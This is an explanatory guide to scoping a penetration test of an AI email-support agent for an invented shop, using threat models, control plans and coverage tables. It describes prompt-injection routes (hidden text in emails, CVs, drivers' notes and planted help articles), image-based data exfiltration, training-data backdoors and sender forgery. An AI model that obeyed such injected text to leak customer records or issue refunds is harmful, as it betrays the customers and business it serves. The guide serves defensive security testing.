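# Using a threat model and control plan to scope a penetration test of an AI system before deployment

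## What a threat model, a control plan and a penetration test are

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security, limited in time and scope. The system's owner appoints testers, who attack it with the methods a criminal or spy might use and then report what worked. Businesses and governments have bought such tests for their networks and websites for decades, and they now buy them for AI systems, often shortly before release. Testers with two weeks cannot try every attack, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritise.

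A design review may already have produced much of what that person needs. It examines a system's design, before or during building, and produces two documents, a threat model and a control plan. The threat model is a structured account of who might attack the system, by what route and to what effect, with the assumptions the reviewers made. A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect an attack, such as a password check or an alarm that goes off when someone downloads the whole customer list. The control plan lists the controls chosen for each threat, along with each control's owner, state of completion and method of checking.

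In technology, "threat" usually means an action that can cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of anyone being able to connect to a program's interface and run commands without logging in. Some security professionals also use the word for the attacker. The difference matters when planning a test because a tester can attempt an action but can do little with a threat model entry that names only an attacker, such as "organised crime".

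### Shostack's four questions

Adam Shostack developed the four questions that now underlie most threat modelling between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that he chose their wording carefully. To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it. The answers to "What can go wrong?" make up the threat model. The answers to "What are we going to do about it?" lead to the control plan. Besides fixing a problem, the team can accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature that creates it.

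That third question is deliberately in the future tense. Shostack considers threat modelling finished once the team has found the problems and added them to its list of work. Building the fixes is a separate job. This keeps threat modelling light enough for teams to do it. It also means that when the reviewers sign a control plan, it largely describes work still to be done. Some of the controls exist, others are half built, and a few may never be built.

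The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats, and later whether it had filed tickets and fixed the problems. Shostack has since widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. He suggests that over the long run, a team can ask whether penetration tests, incident reports and bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who report flaws) are turning up fewer or less severe issues.

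Another guide to threat modelling omits this question because its author thought teams could deal with it elsewhere. Shostack replied that in practice such looking back often gets little attention. His colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, softened the wording to "good enough", which he considers helpful for beginners but hard to assess.

For a system about to be released, Shostack's argument seems stronger. The people who wrote the threat model are unlikely to notice what they left out, and a penetration test is one of the few ways to have someone else check. Comparing the number of findings from year to year is a weak way to use the test, though, because the number falls when the owner buys a shorter test or the testers look in the wrong place, as well as when the design improves. A result is more useful when it is tied to a specific threat and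 a specific control.

### From prediction to correction

The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated 2024) describes an attacker who persuades a contact centre to change the email address on a customer's account, then uses the forgotten-password function to get in. Suppose reviewers include this attack in their threat model, and their control plan requires staff to ring the customer on the number already on file before changing an email address. A penetration tester then phones the centre repeatedly with different stories.

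If the staff ring back every time, the owner has evidence that the control works, at least against those stories and those staff. If some of them don't, the control plan needs a better control or better training. The tester might also discover that the shop's live chat lets anyone change an address without a call. In that case the rule worked as designed, but the threat model was wrong because the reviewers had missed a route. The owner corrects whichever document the test showed to be wrong, and the next test starts from the corrected version.

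Missed routes of this kind are common enough to expect. Shostack advises each team to model the part it is working on, because it can address the threats there, but he accepts that some threats appear only when one looks at the whole system. The telephone team and the chat team may each have a sound threat model and still miss a route that crosses from one part to the other, which a tester attacking the assembled system is free to try.

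British government guidance already describes most of this loop. According to the Government Security Group's *Discovering vulnerabilities* (2025), threat modelling shows a team the likely attack paths and so where to start looking for weaknesses, and each penetration test should begin with a goal, scope and duration drawn from a real threat scenario. The results should reach the people who fix the weaknesses and the people who review whether controls work in operation. The rules are stricter for companies that test government systems. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the testing company and its customer to agree which threats the system has to counter. The company must then test each of those threats against each major component, giving priority to the areas of greatest risk.

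Commercial practice is often looser. Knowles, Baron and McGarr studied the testing industry in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* and found its failures at the beginning and end of engagements, where clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services. They did not see attack methods as the main thing to standardise. The threat model and control plan should guide the start of the test, and the results should be used to update both documents at the end. A customer who has prepared both well can therefore fix much of the problem without waiting for the industry to change.

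### What a test is for

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority for cyber security, and CHECK is its scheme for approving testing companies. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. It compares the test to a visit to the doctor, who may find high blood pressure in time to treat it. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) advises public bodies that buy tests to use them to improve security and to avoid the "tick-box exercise".

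Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a page for software testers that starts from the same NCSC definition, instead compares the test to a financial audit. The finance team tracks the money every day, and the auditors check whether the team's processes are sufficient. On this view, an organisation should use penetration tests to gain assurance about its processes for finding and managing vulnerabilities, not as its main way of finding them.

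Comparing a penetration test to an audit rather than a medical exam affects what people do with the result. A patient who learns of high blood pressure treats it, while a company whose auditors find a missing payment corrects the entry and also asks how its own staff overlooked it. Asking the same question about a test result improves the threat model. The audit comparison suits an owner who has a control plan, because the plan gives the testers something to audit. Testers still need some of a doctor's open-ended curiosity, without which nobody would have tried the live chat.

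Even a well-scoped penetration test provides only narrow assurance. According to *What is a penetration test?* (2023), an article from the Cyber Resilience Centre for the South West, such a test can give confidence that the products and controls tested are configured according to good practice and that the tested components have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities. That confidence applies only to the time of the test.

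### Scans, model evaluations and red teaming

Suppliers sell several other services under similar names, including vulnerability scans, which are automated. According to NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, a typical network scanner finds the services a machine offers, identifies the software and version running each one, and looks these up in a library of products with known flaws. It can make thousands of checks in the time a person needs for a few, and it is good at catching missing updates and default passwords. The NCSC does not consider scanning equal to manual testing in breadth or depth, but recommends regular scans, partly so that testers can spend their time on harder problems.

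A scan of this kind will find an outdated web server underneath a chatbot, but not a prompt that persuades the chatbot to do something it shouldn't, because version numbers don't reveal that weakness. Some newer tools automatically send stock attack prompts to a model. Like other scanners, they cover known attacks cheaply but don't account for what a particular business stands to lose.

In a model evaluation, researchers run an AI model on tasks or questions and score the outputs. They might measure how well it writes code, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. They usually test the model without the tools, data and permissions that a business will later give it. A penetration test examines the whole system to see whether an attacker can reach a goal. A model with excellent evaluation scores may still be part of an insecure system, such as a website that shows one customer's conversations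 to another. A model that is easily fooled may also do little damage if the system gives it no access to anything valuable.

"AI red teaming" has no settled meaning. In conventional security, a red team imitates a specific adversary against a whole organisation, often without warning most of the defenders, largely to learn whether they notice. AI developers use the term for attempts to get harmful or forbidden output from a model, using prompts that people write or another model generates in bulk. In policy discussions, it can cover almost any adversarial testing of AI. A buyer who orders "red teaming" might get a week of attempts to make a chatbot say something offensive and no testing of the database behind it. A contract that specifies what the testers will attack, which goals they will pursue and what they will deliver is safer than one that relies on the label.

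### What an AI system adds

The government guidance described so far covers IT systems in general. Most of it also applies to AI systems, which run on servers and use passwords too. However, systems built on large language models have some properties that don't fit conventional testing practices.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input because it produces text piece by piece, and the software normally chooses each piece partly at random from several likely continuations. An attack that works once against conventional software will generally work again until somebody changes the system, but an attack on a language model may work once, fail six times and then work again. Because one blocked attempt is poor evidence that a control works, testers have to repeat each attack and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated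 goal.

A language model also receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, which combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and any document the system fetches. Databases once had a similar weakness that let attackers type commands into a form field and have the database execute them. Engineers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

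Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or put it in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). For example, if an employer uses a model to rank job applications, an applicant with no account on the employer's system could add a line to her CV, in white letters on a white background, telling the model to place her first. The employer wouldn't see the line, but the software that extracts the CV's text would pass it to the model, which may obey it.

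The damage depends on what actions the model can trigger. The CV ranker produces a list, which a person can check. An agent is an AI system that acts by calling tools such as email, search or payments. The model only writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software carries it out with whatever permissions the developer has granted. That software may be unable to tell whether the request originated with the owner or with a stranger's document. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority, and an agent with broad permissions can easily become one.

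Finally, the model often belongs to an outside provider. The business sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back, but cannot inspect the model itself. The provider may run its own filters, so testers learn little about the business's controls from a blocked attack unless they can tell who blocked it. The provider may also update the model, and earlier test results may not apply to the new version. The UK government's guidance also requires explicit consent from any third-party supplier whose software a test will examine.

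### An invented support agent

The system in the following invented example has all of these properties. An online shop that sells household goods wants an agent to answer its customer support email. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, and it can retrieve help articles and order records, send email and issue refunds. It runs on an outside provider's model, and the shop has not yet opened it to customers.

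Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that her kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph and the invoice. The shop's software combines her email and the contents of the attachments with the shop's standing instructions and sends everything to the provider. The model requests her order record and then the help article on damaged goods, and the software fetches each one and adds it to the text. The model then writes a request to the refund tool with the order number and an amount, and the shop's payment system refunds the money. Finally, the model writes a request to the email tool with a reply to the customer, and the tool sends the reply from the shop's support address.

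The shop wrote the standing instructions, the help articles and the software that operates the tools. The customer wrote the email and supplied the attachments. In the order record, the shop's systems generated the order number and price, and the customer typed her name, address and any note for the driver. The provider controls the model and receives all of this text each time the software calls the model.

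## Writing threats and controls so that they can be tested

The notes from a design review of the shop's agent might include the lines "prompt injection: customer data?" and "we filter prompt injection". The people who sat in the review know roughly what these mean, but a tester who arrives two months later cannot tell which attack the first line calls for or what result would disprove the second. Someone has to turn the first line into a threat statement and the second into a control claim. A control claim states what a control does, where, and under what conditions, precisely enough for a tester to show that it is false.

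### Threat statements

A usable threat statement names an attacker, an entry point, a path through the system, an asset and a harm. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a similar sentence pattern, in which a threat source with certain prerequisites can take an action that leads to an impact on particular assets. In one of its examples, an attacker with access to a public application injects prompts that override the developer's instructions, and the application returns other patients' health data. One of AWS's security tools also keeps these elements in separate fields, which makes a missing one easy to spot.

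The shop's reviewers write six threats in this form. They are invented, like everything else about the shop.

| Threat (invented) | Attacker and entry point | Path | Asset and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anyone who can email the shop, using hidden text in an email or attachment | The model follows the hidden text, fetches another customer's order and emails it to an address the attacker chose | Customer records; a stranger learns a customer's name, address and purchases |
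| T2 | The same attacker and entry point as T1 | The model follows the hidden text and requests a refund that the shop does not owe | The shop's money; direct loss |
| T3 | A customer, using an ordinary email that quotes someone else's order number | The model fetches that order and describes it in the reply | Customer records; disclosure to another customer |
| T4 | Someone with a stolen or misused staff login, using the library of help articles | The model retrieves a planted article while answering other customers and follows the instructions in it | Customer records and money, in every conversation that draws on the article |
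| T5 | Anyone who can email the shop | Thousands of emails, or very long attachments, make the software call the model again and again | The shop's budget and its service; a large bill and slow replies |
| T6 | Someone who has tampered with the provider's model | The altered model makes harmful tool requests | Customer records and money |

The prerequisites in a threat statement determine what access the tester starts with. The attacker in T1 needs only an email account, so the tester should begin with nothing more. For T4, the tester needs a staff login from the shop to avoid spending days stealing a password first.

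AWS calls the path "attack steps" and treats it as optional, because most threats can happen in many ways. It recommends writing some for the highest-priority threats. For a penetration test, reviewers should write at least one path for every threat, since the path shows which controls an attacker would meet. But the tester should be free to try others. T1 has happened if another customer's address reaches the tester's mailbox by any path. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. A rule such as "never send one customer's order to anyone else" gives the tester a goal without prescribing a method.

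### Drawing the data flows

Reviewers find entry points and paths most easily on a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's components as shapes and the data moving between them as arrows. AWS suggests following each flow from request to response and describing what happens at every hop. Reviewers then draw a trust boundary across any arrow where data passes between parties or components they trust to different degrees.

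The shop's diagram shows one boundary between customers and the software that receives their email, and another between the shop and the model's provider. Data crosses the second boundary in both directions. The tool requests coming back from the provider matter at least as much as the text going out, because a stranger's email may have prompted them. Teams tend to focus on the outgoing text, which may contain personal data.

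Customers can also put text into the order database, even though it sits on the shop's own server, because each record includes the customer's note for the driver. An attacker could buy a cheap mug, put instructions for the model in that note and then send a harmless email asking when the mug will arrive. The instructions would reach the model with the order record, after any check on the email had finished. The reviewers therefore add the note as a second entry point for T1 and T2.

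Routes like this one are typical of AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI*, these systems often fail where components join rather than inside a single component. Microsoft's advice on risk treats the software that assembles the model's input as a security boundary in its own right, because adding each piece of text there involves an assumption about who wrote it.

### Control claims

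"We filter prompt injection" leaves a tester with a lot of questions. Which text does the filter read? Does it run before the model sees the text or after? What happens to an email that it catches, and how often does it miss one? The shop's rewritten claim answers them (the figures are invented):

> Before the model reads an email, a classifier on the shop's server checks the body and any text in PDF attachments. If it identifies an injection attempt, the software withholds the email from the model and passes it to staff. The classifier catches at least 95% of the 400 English-language attacks in the shop's sample set. It does not check photographs, drivers' notes or help articles. It is switched on.

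A tester can now disprove the claim by rerunning the sample or by finding a PDF that reaches the model unchecked. The claim also makes clear that instructions written on a photographed piece of paper would get through. It needs to include the sample set because "95% of attacks" can't be tested without knowing which attacks were counted. The 95% rate may not apply to an attacker who rewrites an email until it gets past the filter, since that attacker isn't drawing at random from the shop's 400.

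The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recommends a similar rewriting to model developers. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns a usage policy rule that users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model into a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. The developer, rather than the user, is responsible for meeting this requirement. The institute also wants developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

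The next step in AISI's process is a safeguards plan, which corresponds to the control plan. It covers measures that stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, measures that deny access, and measures that keep both effective over time. Developers then document evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-team results, and involve outsiders in gathering or assessing it. They plan regular reassessments, then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers to answer.

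AISI wrote the principles for safeguards against users who misuse a model, while in T1 a customer may be the victim, but the order of work still suits the shop. The wording "must prevent" suits only some of the shop's controls, because one successful attack in 10,000 attempts would show that the requirement was not met. It is fair to hold a database server that checks who owns an order to that standard. No one expects a classifier to meet it, so a claim about a classifier needs a stated failure rate.

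Each claim should state the kind of control, because that determines how to test it. A fixed check in code gives the same answer to the same request, and a tester can often try it directly, without going through the model. A model-based filter needs many attempts. To test a human procedure, testers need to give realistic cases to the people who normally handle them, on an ordinary working day. The claim should also record whether the control is designed, built or switched on, because only a control that is switched on can stop an attack.

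| Control (invented) | What it does and where | Conditions and limits | Kind | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: injection filter | A classifier on the shop's server withholds suspicious emails from the model | As in the claim above | Model-based filter | T1, T2 |
| C2: reply address | The email tool sends replies only to the address that opened the ticket, whatever address the model writes | Relies on a genuine sender's address; does not check the content | Fixed check in code | T1 |
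| C3: refund approval | The payment system holds any refund above £50 until a member of staff approves it | Considers each refund separately | Human procedure, enforced in code | T2 |
| C4: record filter | The database server returns only orders that belong to the ticket's customer | Relies on a genuine sender's address | Fixed check in code | T1, T3 |
| C5: article review | Two people approve each new or changed help article before publication | They read the raw text that the model will receive | Human procedure | T4 |
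| C6: rate limit | The mail software accepts at most 20 emails an hour from one address | Does not limit an attacker who uses many addresses | Fixed check in code | T5 |

Writing the limits down exposes weaknesses before anyone pays a tester. C2 does nothing against an attacker who opens the ticket himself, because the address on the ticket is then his. In that case C4 has to stop T1. C3 still lets a customer get several refunds of £49. C5 originally required only that two people review each article, and reviewers who looked at the finished web page would have missed white text on a white background.

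AWS recommends at least one control to prevent each threat and one to detect it. Almost all the controls in the shop's plan are preventive. If an attack gets past C1 and C4, nothing in the plan would alert the staff. The shop records this as an open item, meaning a gap with an owner and a due date.

### Assumptions as targets

C2 and C4 both identify the customer by the sender's address, which assumes that the address is genuine. However, the sender of an email can type any address into the "From" line. Receiving mail servers catch many forgeries by checking records that the address's domain publishes, but only if the domain publishes them and the receiving server acts on the result.

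The shop therefore writes the assumption as a statement that could turn out false: "Our mail server rejects any email whose sender's address it cannot verify." A tester can check it in minutes by sending a forged email. If the forgery arrives, C4 will release the victim's orders as though she had asked for them. C2 should still send the reply to her. But the attacker also fills in the email's "Reply-To" line. If the shop's software takes the ticket's address from there, the data goes to the attacker even though both controls work as built.

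The shop cannot test T6's assumption that nobody has tampered with the provider's model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide by security practitioners, divides responsibility for a hosted model between supplier and customer. The supplier operates the model and the servers it runs on. The customer remains responsible for its own application, prompts and retrieved data, for what the tools may do, and for handling and monitoring the output. The guide recommends recording who is responsible for each component, since one product may combine a hosted model with others that the business runs itself. The shop runs its own classifier, for example, so it cannot refer a failure of C1 to the provider.

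### Looking for missing threats

Published catalogues help reviewers notice threats they have left out. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Reviewers check each arrow in the diagram for each kind of attack. The shop's table omits repudiation. If the agent pays an unexplained refund, the shop may not be able to tell which email caused it, so the reviewers add a requirement to log the text that led to each tool request.

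STRIDE is less useful for sorting AI threats than for finding them. When the security company Sophos applied it to AI systems, it listed prompt injection under spoofing and tampering in its table but linked it to spoofing and information disclosure in the text. All three categories fit, because attackers can use prompt injection for many purposes. A team's time is better spent examining the next arrow in the diagram than arguing over the right category.

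More specific lists come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) used thousands of real incidents to compile its latest list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and cross-referenced the list to other catalogues. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems search documents), and improper output handling. The shop's six threats fall under the first six categories, and the other four categories have no obvious counterpart in its table.

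Improper output handling matters in the shop's case. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, recounts an attack on Google's chatbot Bard. Instructions in a malicious document made the model display an image from the attacker's website, with the user's chat history added to the image's web address. Loading the image sent the history to the attacker. A planted help article could make the shop's agent include such an image in its reply to an innocent customer. The reply would go to the ticket's own address, as C2 requires, but the customer's details would reach the attacker when her email program loaded the image. The shop needs a control that removes external images from replies, and it records the lack of one as another open item.

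OWASP (2025) has a separate list for agents and connects its entries to incidents such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first three entries as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives, legitimate tools that an agent misuses, and credentials that it reuses or leaks. These are close to T1, T2 and T3. The full list in Giskard (2025) also includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents, so the shop's reviewers return to C3. If the staff member approving a £200 refund sees only the agent's summary of the case, the attacker's text may have shaped that summary, so the approver should see the original email. Another entry, insecure communication between agents, doesn't apply because the shop has only one agent, and the reviewers record that reason in case the shop adds another.

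MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is more detailed. It catalogues attackers' goals against AI systems and the techniques they use to reach them, and is most helpful for writing paths. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, revises it often enough that reviewers should note which version they used. The data file has reached version 2026.07, and Cunningham (2026), in *Secure AI v2 Release*, reports new techniques, countermeasures and case studies, and a filter for technique maturity.

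No threat catalogue contains a business's own rules. If a fraudster keeps each refund at £49 to stay under a limit the shop chose, that attack would be hard to find by reading ATLAS. The OWASP AI Exchange describes top-ten lists as tools for awareness, not complete accounts of the threats, so a threat model that covers all ten entries may still miss major threats.

NCC Group's method starts from the model instead of a list. nccdavid proposes that designers treat the model as a potential attacker, because anyone who can get text into it can influence what it does. For every asset the model can reach, the reviewers ask what would stop a hostile model from abusing it. If the shop's model is the attacker, C1 is irrelevant, because the attack no longer needs a malicious email. C2, C3 and C4 still apply, since they run in the shop's own software and work the same way whether or not the model is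 hostile. This makes T6 partly testable after all, because the tester can leave the model out, write the harmful tool requests by hand and see what the shop's software does with them.

nccdavid calls filters and supervising models "soft" controls and considers them too weak to be a main defence. That judgement dates from February 2024 and shouldn't stand in for a measurement of C1. The design rule holds up better than the verdict on filters. Even a much improved filter will sometimes miss an attack, and the shop then depends on whatever limits the model's reach.

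### Starting from the attack or from the threat model

Using ATLAS or an OWASP list in this way means starting with a known attack and working out whether someone could carry it out on the design. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, calls this top-down analysis and lists two drawbacks: a team has to examine the product afresh for every new attack, and it needs to see inside every part of the product. A business that rents its model cannot see inside it.

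Their bottom-up alternative starts from the weaknesses already in the threat model. For each one, the team records what it would let an attacker do, and to which asset. The method has eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, training data and the model's parameters, and nine degrees of control over them, from reading or changing everything to only observing that the system uses an asset. The team also records the least control that each published attack requires. An attack is in scope if the recorded weaknesses provide everything it needs.

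One of the nine, "contribute", means adding to an asset without being able to read it. Anyone who emails the shop can contribute to the model's input. Once the shop has recorded this, it can tell that a newly published attack requiring only this access is relevant, without analysing the whole system again.

The paper's main worked example is a backdoor, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that a chosen pattern later triggers bad behaviour. The attack works only if the attacker can both contribute to the training data and put the trigger into the model's input. For T6, the shop's customers can already supply a trigger by email, so the shop is relying on the provider to have kept its training data clean. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow a team to justify such an assumption by the supplier's reputation, records of where the component came from, or wide use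 and study of the model. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a provider, but the shop should keep them separate from test results.

The bottom-up method saves the most work for companies with many products and a steady supply of new attacks to assess. A shop with one agent gains less, and the method can't reveal attacks that depend on a weakness its reviewers never recorded. For example, the analysis would have missed the driver's note if nobody had drawn the order database carefully. Intel's paper describes the existing frameworks as complementary to its own. For a single system, it is sensible to write the threats from the diagram first and then try known attacks against them.

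### Comparing the design with the build

The test usually takes place weeks or months after the design review, and developers change the system in the meantime. Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only when it reflects how the system actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. A few days before testing begins, an engineer who runs the system, preferably not the control plan's author, should compare the threat model and control plan with the version that the tester will attack.

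The engineer first lists the tools and data sources that the agent can reach and compares them with the diagram. A tool that a developer added for a demonstration and forgot to remove is a new path. Next, the engineer finds the setting for each control and triggers the control once with a harmless test. At the shop, the engineer sends an email from the sample of known attacks, asks the email tool to write to a different address, requests a refund of £51, asks the database for someone else's order, and tries to publish an article with one approval. These tests establish only that each control is there, not how well it resists a determined attacker.

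The shop's control plan now lists all six controls as switched on, and the first five respond when the engineer tests them. The engineer then sends 21 emails from one address within an hour, and the agent answers every one. A developer had built the sixth control, C6, and switched it on in the spring, but turned it off a month later because it was blocking a transfer of old emails. Nobody turned it back on or updated the plan.

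The shop records C6 as an open item, built but switched off, and T5 has no working control until someone changes the setting. If the shop had missed that C6 was off, the tester might have spent a day flooding the agent with email and reported that the rate limit failed. The shop could then have redesigned a limit that had nothing wrong with it.

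## Deciding what the test covers

The shop can afford 15 days of one tester's time, which isn't enough to try every attack path against every control. It therefore has to choose what to test before the tester arrives. It records the choice in a coverage table, which links each threat to its controls, the planned tests and the results.

### Building the coverage table

Each threat gets a row. The shop copies in the controls from its control plan, along with any assumption they rely on, and writes at least one test for each control claim. The table also has a results column, not shown here, which stays empty until the test.

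| Threat (invented) | Controls and assumptions | Planned tests |
|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden text sends a customer's order to an attacker | C1, C2, C4; the mail server rejects forged senders | Put instructions in an email, a PDF, a photograph and a driver's note; spread them over several emails; forge a sender; write harmful tool requests by hand |
| T2: hidden text triggers a refund | C1, C3 | Ask for several refunds of £49; hide refund instructions in emails and notes; send misleading cases to the staff who approve refunds |
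| T3: a customer asks about someone else's order | C4; the same assumption about senders | Quote other customers' order numbers; ask the database server directly for their orders |
| T4: a planted help article misleads the agent | C5 | Submit an article containing instructions from a staff login; follow it through review, search and reply |
| T5: a flood of emails | C6 | Send 21 emails from one address within an hour; attach very long files |
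| T6: someone has tampered with the provider's model | None at the shop; the provider's contract | None |

Blank cells are useful because they show gaps. A threat with no control is an open item, and if a control has no planned test, the shop will learn nothing about it from the penetration test. C4 appears in two rows, so one set of direct requests to the database server covers both.

The wording of the T4 tests follows OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, which recommends putting a planted document through the real publishing process and checking that the search retrieves it before testing whether the model obeys it. Pasting the article into the model's input tests only the model's response. If the agent ignores a published article, the tester needs the retrieval check to tell whether the model resisted the instructions or the search never found them.

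The same guide tells teams to set minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many sample attacks. It treats an untested threat category as a finding, so T6 keeps its row even though nobody will test it. Without such a table, testers can easily end up trying only what is quickest. In the blog post *AI pentest scoping playbook*, devansh complains that organisations pay large sums to "AI red teams" that try only a few prompt injections.

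### Dividing the days

The shop sets aside 2 of its 15 days for setup, 8 for the listed threats, 3 for open exploration, 1 for reporting and 1 for retesting whatever it fixes. It then has to divide the 8 days among the five threats.

The reviewers have already scored each threat twice. They rated its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, first as if the shop had no controls and then as if every control worked as claimed. The second score is the residual risk, or the risk left after the controls are applied, and it is only a prediction until the controls are tested.

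The controls lower T1's score from 20 to 5. If they turn out to be useless, the real risk is 20 while the shop's records show 5. That gap of 15 depends entirely on untested controls. The shop divides its eight days of testing among the threats in proportion to their gaps, which add up to 40, so T1 gets 15/40 of the time, or three days.

| Threat (invented) | Before controls (likelihood × impact) | After controls | Gap | Days by formula | Final days |
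|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 15 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| T2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| T3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| T4 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| T5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 40 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Ranking the threats by residual risk would have put T4 first. The reviewers expect C5 to catch blatant instructions in a help article but not subtle ones, so they lowered T4's impact but not its likelihood. A test might well confirm that judgement, but the shop already knows T4 needs a better control. It has more to lose if it is wrong about T1, a serious risk it believes it has almost eliminated.

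The formula doesn't account for how long a control takes to test. T3 depends on C4, a fixed check, and a tester can try all the obvious ways round it in a day. T1 also depends on C1, a model-based filter, which takes many attempts to test at each entry point. The shop therefore moves a day from T3 to T1. It divides T1's four days into half a day for forged senders and handwritten tool requests, two and a half days for injections through every entry point, and one day for attacks spread over several emails. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing these longer sequences separately, because a model that doesn't follow an instruction in one message may follow it after several.

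A threat with no control has a gap of zero and gets no time. Leaving it out of the test makes sense only if the missing control is already an open item, because the tester would then only confirm what the shop knows. T5 was nearly such a threat. Its residual score of 3 assumes that C6 is working, but C6 is switched off, so the shop has to turn it back on before the test or spend the five hours planned for T5 on something else.

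Control owners may try to influence the scores. A claim that a control removes nearly all of a risk rightly leads to more testing. An owner who wants to avoid testing can claim a smaller reduction, but must then defend a higher residual risk when the shop decides whether to release the agent. In tests of British government systems under the CHECK scheme, the formula can set only the depth of testing, because the scheme requires testers to cover every agreed threat.

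### How far to trust the scores

Multiplying these ratings has a well-known flaw. The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them treats an impact of 4 as twice as bad as an impact of 2, although the scale only shows that it is worse.

The shop's allocation changes if each level of impact is really about twice as bad as the one below, so that the five levels are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The reviewers' judgements stay the same, and only the numbers attached to them change. The gaps become 48, 16, 32, 24 and 4, and the formula now gives T1 3.1 days, T2 1.0, T3 2.1, T4 1.5 and T5 0.3. T1 and T3 get about the same time as before, but T4 gets almost twice as much and now gets more than T2.

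A published ranking of testers is just as sensitive to scoring choices. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, scored each vulnerability by adding a rating for technical difficulty to a weight for severity, from 8 for critical down to 1 for informational. A client who cared only about severity would have swapped the people who came first and fourth overall.

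The shop can still use the formula, because it has to divide the days somehow and a written rule is easier to challenge than a hunch. But it should try a second set of labels and rely only on the parts of the result that are the same under both. T1 deserves the most time under either set, while the choice between T2 and T4 is a matter of judgement. For T2, the shop could replace the impact score with an estimate in pounds, since it knows how many refunds it pays and how large they are.

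### Checking the table against OWASP's guides

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025 and presents it as the first open standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. The guide has a chapter on threat modelling, followed by tests in four layers. The OWASP repository holds 32 test cases. The last column of the table below matches them to the shop's threats by the test cases' titles.

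| Layer | Test cases | Examples | Relevance to the shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection; sensitive data leak; limits on agentic behaviour | T1 to T4 |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks; poisoned training sets | Evasion of C1, which the shop runs itself; the rest falls under T6 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Resource exhaustion; plugin boundary violations; supply chain tampering | T2, T5 and T6 |
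| Data | 5 | Runtime exfiltration; training data exposure | T1; the provider holds the training data |

OWASP uses "trustworthiness" to mean more than security. Its application-layer tests include checks for biased content, invented facts, toxic output and explainability. A shop may have good reasons to run these, but they won't show whether a stranger can obtain a customer's address. A buyer who simply orders "the OWASP tests" could spend much of 15 days of testing on questions outside the threat model.

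The guide works better as a check on a finished coverage table. The shop goes through the 32 titles and finds one, on disclosure of the system's prompt, that matches nothing in its own list. It records the reason, which is that the prompt contains no secrets, but still asks the tester to spend a few minutes trying to extract the prompt in case a developer has since added a password.

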